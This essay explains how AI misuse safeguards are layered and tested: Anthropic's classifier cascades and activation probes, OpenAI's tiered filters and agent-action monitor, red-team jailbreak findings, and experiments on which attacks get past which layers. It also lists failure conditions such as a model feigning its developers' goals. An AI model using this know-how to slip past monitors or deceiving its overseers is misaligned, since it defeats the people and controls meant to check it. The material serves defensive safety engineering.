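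Anthropic paid outside red teamers to attack both versions with eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red teamers reported that these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

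The comparison is imperfect because the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier results had shown that a system's resistance to attack depends more on the classifiers than on the model they guard.

### What a cascade costs

The next version still classified the prompt and response together but no longer ran a large model on every exchange. A small exchange classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a larger one, which used about three times as much compute per exchange. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

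The average cost of a two-stage cascade is simple to calculate:

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 1/3 of a unit on every exchange, and the second, which runs on 10% of exchanges, adds an average of 0.10, for a total of 0.433. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Better screening could have saved at most 23%, even if the first stage had escalated nothing. To save more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage.

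It replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses so little compute that the first term is nearly zero. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total was roughly 0.055 units. For a million exchanges, that equals 55,000 runs of the larger classifier, compared with 433,000 for the earlier cascade and a million for the larger classifier alone. These figures imply a 7.9-fold reduction in compute from the earlier cascade to the probe-based one, and Anthropic measured a reduction of roughly eightfold.

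The formula fits the first cascade less well. It predicts that the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running its larger classifier on all traffic. Anthropic reports a total saving of 5.4 times over the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, leaving a factor of 1.8 for everything else. The saving may be smaller than predicted because escalated exchanges are longer than average or because the cascade has overheads that the formula omits.

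### The probe

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates long lists of numbers, its activations, which represent what it has taken from the text so far. The model needs these numbers to write its answer anyway, so a probe gets them free. Anthropic's probe estimates the probability of harm after each token:

p(harmful, given the text up to token t) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

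Here ψₜ is a single list of the activations at token t from every stage of the network. W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe learns both W and b in training. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. This gives a logit, which the function σ converts into a probability.

This takes very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

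Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge at every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because half the examples that open with it are labelled harmful.

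Anthropic changed the probe's training in two ways. It averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. It also gave each position t a weight proportional to exp(zₜ/τ), where zₜ is the averaged logit and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a logit of 4 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one with a logit of 0. The probe incurs almost no penalty for low scores on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, provided that it gives high scores later. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty, which suits a system where one alarm ends the answer.

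Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the large one, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks had been recorded earlier against other versions, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

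The probe also turned out to be useful after escalation. It tends to err on different exchanges from the classifier, so the two together did better than either alone. In the production system, the decision on an escalated exchange uses both logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This makes the second stage an ensemble inside a cascade. If the blocking threshold were zero, a probe score of +3 would lead to a block unless the classifier's score was below about −3.7. The exact weights probably matter little, since an equal split did almost as well as the best weighting in Anthropic's experimental ensembles. Anthropic chose that best weighting using the same attacks it used to measure the ensembles, which can make the results look better than they are.

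### Four systems compared

The table compares the four versions. Compute is relative to the pair of separate classifiers, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
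| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

Most of the measured gain in robustness came from using one classifier to evaluate the request and the answer together. The cascade matched that classifier's rate of vulnerabilities with less than a fifth of the compute. The production system had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability, so it is weak evidence of a further improvement. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

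No attack in the paid programme worked on all eight questions against either of those two systems. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The cost figures are easier to trust. Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the rebuilt pair costs about the same, the production system adds less than 1%. At that level, computing cost is no longer much reason to leave classifiers out, or to run them only on customers who seem risky.

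Refusals rose in the last step, from 36 exchanges in 100,000 with the previous cascade to 50 with the production system. Anthropic measured the production system's rate in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The other rates come from the first week after each launch, so the traffic may have differed. All four rates include correct refusals, as does the figure of less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5, so none of them is a false refusal rate.

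Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the pipeline refuses 500. If the probe blocked everything it now escalates, the refusal rate would be about 110 times as high.

### OpenAI's two tiers

The misuse pipeline around GPT-6 Astra is also a cascade. Anthropic's probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful, whereas OpenAI's first tier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. This tier consists of fast classifiers, some of which use the model's activations while others are separate models, and a flag from any one of them escalates the conversation. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then assigns the answer to a category in a threat taxonomy, if one applies, and blocks high-risk answers.

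Topic is easier to judge than harm, so a topic classifier should make fewer mistakes about attacks that look like ordinary science. But it also escalates biology students' homework. If a topic classifier escalated 20% of traffic and Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5%, then by the cost formula the same kind of second-tier classifier would cost about 3.6 times as much behind the topic classifier. A second-tier model that reasons before it decides would generally cost more per exchange. A topic classifier can also miss attacks that hide the subject altogether.

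Because the reasoner assigns a category from the taxonomy instead of a single harm score, OpenAI's pipeline can treat the same category differently for different users. For example, OpenAI blocks large-scale automated vulnerability research for ordinary accounts but can allow some of this dual-use work for vetted defenders, while still blocking the most dangerous categories for everyone. Anthropic would need a similar arrangement for the four categories it published for Claude Fable 5 if it ever opened the high-risk dual-use category to known good actors on the same model.

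OpenAI also trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they would be less likely to fail together.

### Stopping an answer partway

A classifier can check an answer while the model writes it or after the answer is complete. Checking afterward lets the classifier use the whole answer and ensures that nothing harmful reaches the user before the decision, but it delays the response. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the user sees nothing for 20 seconds while it writes a 1,000-token answer.

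Chat products normally show the answer as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues therefore designed their output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and to stop the answer if the prediction passes a threshold. Each prediction is based on an incomplete answer, and each is another chance for error. If each token carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the classifier would wrongly stop almost 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real errors are not independent, but these repeated chances for a false alarm are why Anthropic averages its probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens.

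Stopping an answer partway also leaves the user with the text already shown, which may be harmful. During the 2025 red teaming, a flaw in Anthropic's deployment let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this flaw. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which would include the last line of a set of instructions. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

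As a compromise for its higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers while the model writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, OpenAI pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer ends there if it is and resumes otherwise. Most users get an immediate answer, and a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal. The pause helps only if it starts before the harmful part appears, which may be why OpenAI describes the classifiers as checking for signs that the model is about to produce it.

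When the model can act as well as write, late detection does more harm. OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra that looks for actions outside the user's instructions, such as unauthorised transfers of data. It runs alongside the agent without delaying each step, and it can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. What it can do depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some connections carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can send an alert about a single request but cannot link requests together or pause the agent. OpenAI also warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A developer can tolerate that delay for a mistake that someone can reverse, such as a wrongly edited file with a backup. The pipeline has to finish its check before a payment or a database deletion goes ahead.

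## How much protection another layer adds

Suppose a pipeline has ten layers in series and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, an attack gets past all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Dung and Mai (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to explain the appeal of layering, then drop the assumption of independence. If all ten layers miss the same attacks, 10% of attacks still get through, so nine of the layers add no protection.

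Real pipelines fall between these extremes. To estimate where a pipeline falls, a developer has to know how often its layers miss the same attacks, which can't be calculated from each layer's separate miss rate.

### The arithmetic for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that two layers miss. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

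p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the share expected if the layers were independent, and correlation accounts for the rest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to AI safeguards. They point out that it is exact only when both layers judge the same input, so it does not cover a layer that rewrites the request before passing it to the next.

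If each layer misses 10% of attacks, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of attacks past both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops almost half of the attacks the first one misses, but 5.5 times as many get through both as would if the layers failed independently. Small correlations matter more when each layer misses few attacks. If each layer misses only 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share that gets past both from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

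The correlation can also be low for a layer that adds nothing. Suppose a strict layer misses 1% of attacks and a lax one misses 10%, including everything the strict layer misses. Removing the lax layer would let no more attacks through, yet ρ is only about 0.3, because two yes-or-no results can have a correlation of 1 only if they are equally common. The last column of the table is easier to interpret, since it directly measures what the extra layer stops.

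By this arithmetic, adding a less accurate layer can reduce missed attacks more than adding an accurate one, if its failures overlap less with those of the existing layers. Suppose a pipeline's only layer misses 10% of attacks. Adding another that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, reduces the share that gets past both to 5.5%. Adding an independent layer that misses half of all attacks reduces it to 5%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a technique whose failures differ from those of other techniques often deserves more research effort than a more reliable one that shares their failures.

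### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can have correlated failures even if their builders worked independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA study of N-version programming. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, the system runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output.

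Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If an engineer picks two versions independently, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications.

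The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose that half of all attacks are plain requests, of which each layer misses 2%, and half are disguised requests, of which each layer misses 18%. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two layers both miss 0.04% of the plain requests and 3.24% of the disguised ones, which averages to 1.64% of all attacks, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. The correlation between the layers' misses is only about 0.07, but its effect grows with the number of layers. With ten such layers, independence predicts that one attack in ten billion would get through, but the actual rate would be about 180 times as high.

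Even this estimate is too favourable if the attacker can learn. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random in fixed proportions. An attacker who discovers that disguised requests work better will stop sending plain ones, and 3.24% of that attacker's requests will get past two layers.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much varying difficulty could reduce the benefit of extra versions. In one of their examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions with a majority vote reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than a hundred-thousandfold if they failed independently. An engineer who wanted a failure rate below one in a billion would need seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures.

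Majority voting can also make failure more likely on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a single version fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, and adding more versions raises the failure rate further. This problem affects classifiers that vote on each request, but not layers in series.

### False refusals add up too

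If three independent layers in series each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Ten such layers block 9.6%.

Correlation between layers reduces the number of harmless requests the pipeline blocks. If all three layers wrongly block the same ones, the pipeline still blocks only 1% of harmless requests. A developer would therefore want layers that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests. Such layers are hard to find, because a layer that responds to different evidence will probably disagree with the others about both attacks and harmless requests.

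A fair test of an extra layer should also compare it with what the developer could do without it. If adding a layer raises false refusals from 1% to 2%, the developer could instead tighten the old layer's threshold until it also blocks 2% of harmless requests. The new layer is worthwhile only if it stops more attacks than the stricter threshold would.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests.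 Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests. Their individual failure rates imply only about 127 such tests if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed in 323 tests, and one version from Irvine failed in all of those tests too.

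Many of the shared failures came from similar misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave similar answers, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

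The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should not calculate reliability as if the versions were independent, not that having several versions is useless. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

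### Weaknesses shared by alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making models behave safely. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail and judged which techniques each condition would affect.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like those they rated highly. A variant uses another AI model as the rater. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged all three to be vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

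- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
- A model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

On this analysis, adding AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalisation to human feedback would close none of these gaps. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations to influence its behaviour, avoids three of the five weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, avoids the problem of early pretence. Combining human feedback with both would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered, provided that the techniques are compatible and that debate works in practice,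 neither of which is certain.

Dung and Mai call these judgements about techniques exploratory. A developer cannot calculate ρ from their table, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to a deceptive model but fail on different occasions. The table does give the developer a list of conditions to test.

### A probe compared with a second classifier

Anthropic compared the failures of actual safeguards while developing its probe-based cascade. Cunningham and colleagues scored recorded jailbreak attempts with the activation probe and with the two separate classifiers from the earlier cascade. For each pair of layers, they calculated the rank correlation between scores, which measures how similarly the two layers order the attempts from least to most suspicious.

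The probe agreed less with the larger classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other, which helps explain why the probe and the larger classifier work well together. Averaging the two classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain. Anthropic set every combination to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the better combination did not do better by blocking more.

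All three layers were trained on the same kind of data. For the probe, Anthropic even replaced the original labels with scores from another of its classifiers. The probe's use of activations instead of text seems to have mattered more than this overlap in training.

### Seven layers around two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap among many kinds of safeguard under attacks that adapted to each one. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B, a model of similar age and size that refuses more readily. They chose a weakly protected model for the main experiment because nobody can measure whether layers fail together if the layers rarely fail.

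They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the tendency of two layers to fail on the same harmful requests when testers attack each layer separately with prompts tailored to it.
- Prompt-level co-failure is the tendency of two layers to fail on exactly the same prompt. This is the correlation in the two-layer formula.
- The assembled-stack residual is the share of attacks that succeeds when testers attack the whole pipeline.

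Two layers can be co-vulnerable without co-failing. For example, one version of a request might get past a filter for strange-looking text and another might get past a classifier for harmful meaning, while no version gets past both. Neither co-vulnerability nor co-failure gives the residual, because one layer can change what the next one receives.

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. One attack was a genetic search that repeatedly recombined stock sentences around each harmful request and kept the most promising prompts. In the other, a rewriting attack, a language model revised its own prompts after each reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times. The table gives the results for Vicuna with one layer at a time.

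| Layer | How it works | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own refusals only | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | Checks activations halfway through the network | 73% | 21% | 26% |
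| Early probe | Checks activations near the start of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Standing instructions encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several altered copies of the request and a vote decides | 65% | 19% | 20% |

The overlap between pairs of layers is weak evidence that they share weaknesses, because two layers that did nothing would show about the same overlap. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between the requests that got past two separately attacked layers ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, the requests that succeeded in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Only 5 of the 21 pairs exceeded this baseline, and by at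 most 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three estimates behind it (0.564 to 0.658).

Most of the overlap came from differences between the requests. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model answered each one removed 71% of the average correlation among the pairs of layers that did not include the guard model. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard, which resembles Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The layers are not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to think any two layers share a weakness specific to them.

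Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed along Vicuna's own answers. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison, since otherwise two layers that block nothing appear to share a weakness.

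### Predicted and measured results for the whole pipeline

With all seven layers, the genetic search succeeded on 2.3% of requests, close to the 3% for the guard model alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six layers without the guard model. Those six together let through 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. Multiplying their separate success rates gives about 14%, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times.

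Alotaibi and Ahmed used a more careful prediction, the share of requests that had succeeded against all six layers when each was attacked separately. It came to 47.3%, which was still ten percentage points too low. They also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone. The predictions for the pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 points too low.

They attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers, but luck in the attacks probably explains much of them. A search that succeeds on a request in one run may fail on it in the next. The two-layer formula implies that two runs against Vicuna without safeguards, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. That is seven points below a single run's success rate, about the same gap as for the pairs, even though there are no layers to interact. Whether the cause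 is interaction or luck, the separate results make the pipeline look safer than it is.

The results for harmless requests are better evidence that the layers interact, because they involve no search for a successful attack. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60% of the harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one layer, but the assembled pipeline refused 83%. It refused 23 requests that every layer had allowed separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the two layers that change how the model generates its answer. The refusal-priming prompt alters the model's instructions, and the aggregator then combines answers to altered requests by vote, so together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The harmless requests in this test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

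Which layers looked useful also depended on the attack, so a developer who tested with only one attack would have kept the wrong layer for the other. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the genetic search but 19% from the rewriting attack, although the rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The guard model added little protection against the rewriting attack, which succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the genetic search but reduced the rewriting attack's success rate to 7%, the lowest for that attack.

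On Llama 2, genetic search failed against the full pipeline in all 300 attempts, but the pipeline also refused all 100 harmless counterparts and all 400 requests in another harmless set. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks got through. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best single layer let through 5.3%.

### Why Anthropic's results look better

Two layers can complement each other only if each stops some attacks. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, while the two probes on Vicuna blocked none of the prompts from the genetic search. Unlike Anthropic's probe, each Vicuna probe uses activations from only one stage of the network. Cunningham and colleagues found that their own probe missed more attacks when it didn't use all the stages.

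The attacks also differed. Vicuna's middle probe blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests, so it would have looked strong in a test with simple attacks. The genetic search defeated it by finding prompts that the probe scored as harmless. Anthropic measured its correlations on recorded attacks that were not aimed at the probe, and the correlations might rise if an attacker targeted the probe and the classifier together. The best evidence against a serious shared weakness is the red teaming of the combined system, in which participants could adjust their attacks and found only one high-risk vulnerability.

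The two studies also used different statistics. Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated yes-or-no failures, which give little information about a layer that rarely fails. All six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less on the genetic search, mainly because the guard model blocked nearly everything. Anthropic used a rank correlation of scores, which still vary when two layers block almost every attack. But this correlation is not the ρ in the two-layer formula, so testers can't use it to calculate how many attacks get past both layers.

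The results are therefore compatible. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that how strong a layer is, and how much it overlaps with others, depends on the whole set of layers, the attack and the protected model. Their figures come from small models about three years old, so they are not suitable estimates for a current commercial pipeline. Anthropic's figures come from a pipeline much closer to commercial use, but they do not apply to pipelines with a different probe or classifier.

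### When another layer makes things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

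Common-mode errors occur when an added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* describes one of Sagan's examples, an aircraft with two extra engines. The extra engines make it less likely that all the engines stop, but they also double the number that could explode and bring down the plane. In an AI pipeline, the new failure may come from the connection between layers. Suppose two independent layers together miss 1% of attacks and a third would reduce this to 0.1%. If a bug in connecting the third layer lets 1% of attacks skip every check, about 1.1% get through, so adding the layer makes the pipeline less safe.

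Social shirking means people take less care because they expect others to catch the problem. A team might put less effort into a model's refusals because it expects classifiers to block the worst requests. SecureBio found a weakness of this kind that other safeguards had hidden in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody has shown that shirking caused it.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because the system seems safer. A developer might release a more dangerous model, or offer it to more people, because it has added a layer. This can be reasonable. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 widely only because it had safeguards. But if the developer wrongly assumes that the layers are independent, the added risk may be larger than the added protection.

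Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards differ from separate technical components because they affect each other's performance. He adds that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety task, which would include reviewing an AI pipeline's alerts. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects could outweigh the benefit of more guards, but not how often they do in real organisations.

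In the Llama 2 experiment, adding a layer may have weakened protection. On one set of 100 attack prompts, 42% succeeded against the unprotected model and 53% succeeded with the perturbation aggregator. The aggregator makes small changes to copies of the request to disrupt the attack, then selects an answer by vote. If the changes disrupt the model's refusals instead, most of the copies get a harmful answer and the vote selects one of them. The increase could be due to chance, and the aggregator made almost no difference on another set of prompts.

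The reply to Sagan is that layers do not have to be independent to be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the share of attacks that succeed whenever it blocks any that the first lets through. Even in Eckhardt and Lee's example, five versions with correlated failures were about a hundred times as reliable as one.

This reply assumes that adding a layer does not change the others, which Sagan disputes. The assumption is fairly safe for a classifier that can only block, as long as the developer does not weaken anything else in response. It is less safe for a layer that rewrites requests or changes the model's instructions, and least safe for people who know that somebody else is also checking.

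### Choosing layers that fail differently

The 27 student programs show that using separate teams is not enough. Knight and Leveson suggest borrowing from hardware engineers, who look for causes that would disable several parts at once and change the design to remove those causes. A developer can do something similar with a table like Dung and Mai's, with the layers in rows and difficult conditions, such as a rare language, coded text or a stolen account, in columns. A new layer would help most against any condition that defeats all the existing ones.

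If an input classifier, an exchange classifier and an activation probe all judge one conversation at a time, a fourth classifier of the same kind would probably also miss attacks spread over many conversations. Account-level monitoring might catch fewer attacks overall but still add more protection, because it could catch some that the other layers miss.

Differences in training also matter, because classifiers that learn from the same examples may share the same gaps. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in ordinary programs, where testing and repair make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Similarly, retraining every layer on the same collection of jailbreaks can make the layers more alike, and they may all miss attacks that the collection lacks. Giving some layers different examples might preserve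 more variety, though each layer would then learn from fewer known attacks.

Developers can compare candidate layers most directly by running them on attacks that the existing pipeline misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test attacks get through. If one candidate blocks 45 of those 100 and another blocks 80, the second adds more protection, even if it blocks fewer of the full 1,000. For a fair comparison, the developer should set both candidates to add the same number of false refusals. The developer should also test several kinds of attack, since the guard model and the refusal-priming prompt swapped ranks when the attack changed.

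This comparison becomes harder as the pipeline improves. If the pipeline misses only 1% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks leaves about ten for comparing the candidates, too few to tell whether one did better by chance. The developer then needs a much larger set of attacks, or red teamers who can find new ones that get past the existing layers.

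## Dividing the system into parts that can be tested separately

To compare two candidate layers fairly, a developer has to swap one for the other while keeping everything else the same. A pipeline allows this only if its designers planned for it, because layers drawn as separate boxes in a diagram may still depend on one another in ways the diagram leaves out.

### What makes a part a module

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to make every shifted version, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. The first division followed the flowchart, with separate modules to read the text, make the shifted lines, sort them and print them. All four depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the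 storage meant changing every module. In the second division, a single module stored the lines, and a change in storage affected only that module. The others could retrieve text only through it, by specifying a particular character of a particular word.

The two versions differ in how much the author of one part has to know about the rest, even though they might be identical as running programs. Parnas's criterion is that each module should hide a design decision from the others, behind an interface that reveals as little as possible about the module's inner workings. This helps when the hidden decision is likely to change.

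Designers usually divide a safeguard pipeline by processing step, with one part to check the request, one to run the model and one to check the answer. But the decisions that change most often affect several steps. If the input classifier, the output classifier and the human reviewers each have their own copy of the rules on what counts as harm, a new rule requires three edits, and someone may forget one. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by generating its classifiers' training examples from one written constitution, although the model learns its refusals in separate training.

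An interface can also specify too much. Parnas criticised his own second design because it specified the order of the shifted lines, which no other module needed, and so ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. A classifier that passes on a raw score instead of a decision carries a similar risk. If a second classifier and a reviewers' dashboard both rely on scores above 0.7, retraining the first classifier may shift its scores and disrupt both. But hiding the scores would prevent an ensemble like Anthropic's from combining them. A developer who exposes them should define what they mean, for example that 70% of exchanges scored 0.7 are harmful in a stated test set, and check this again after each retraining.

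### One model with different safeguards

Keeping safeguards outside the model lets a developer offer versions with different safeguards without training a new model for each, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

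Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, which saves some testing. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly. Testers can also estimate the effect of the classifiers by giving both products the same cyber tasks, since the safeguards should account for most of the difference in the results.

In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, and they ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Claude Opus 4.8. Blocking is the right choice for a component test because answers from Opus would make it harder to tell what the classifiers had done. But ordinary users get the version that passes flagged requests to Opus. If Opus could complete a tenth of the tasks, an attacker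 using the product could too, but the component test would still show no progress.

### Replacing one layer

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that biology-related switches to the weaker model, called fallbacks, fell by about 85%. It first rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then updated the training data to match, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 much more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

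The announcement doesn't mention retraining Fable 5 itself. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Keeping the classifier separate let the company launch with a crude version and refine it later. It had similarly trained a new cyber classifier in under three weeks in June to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found.

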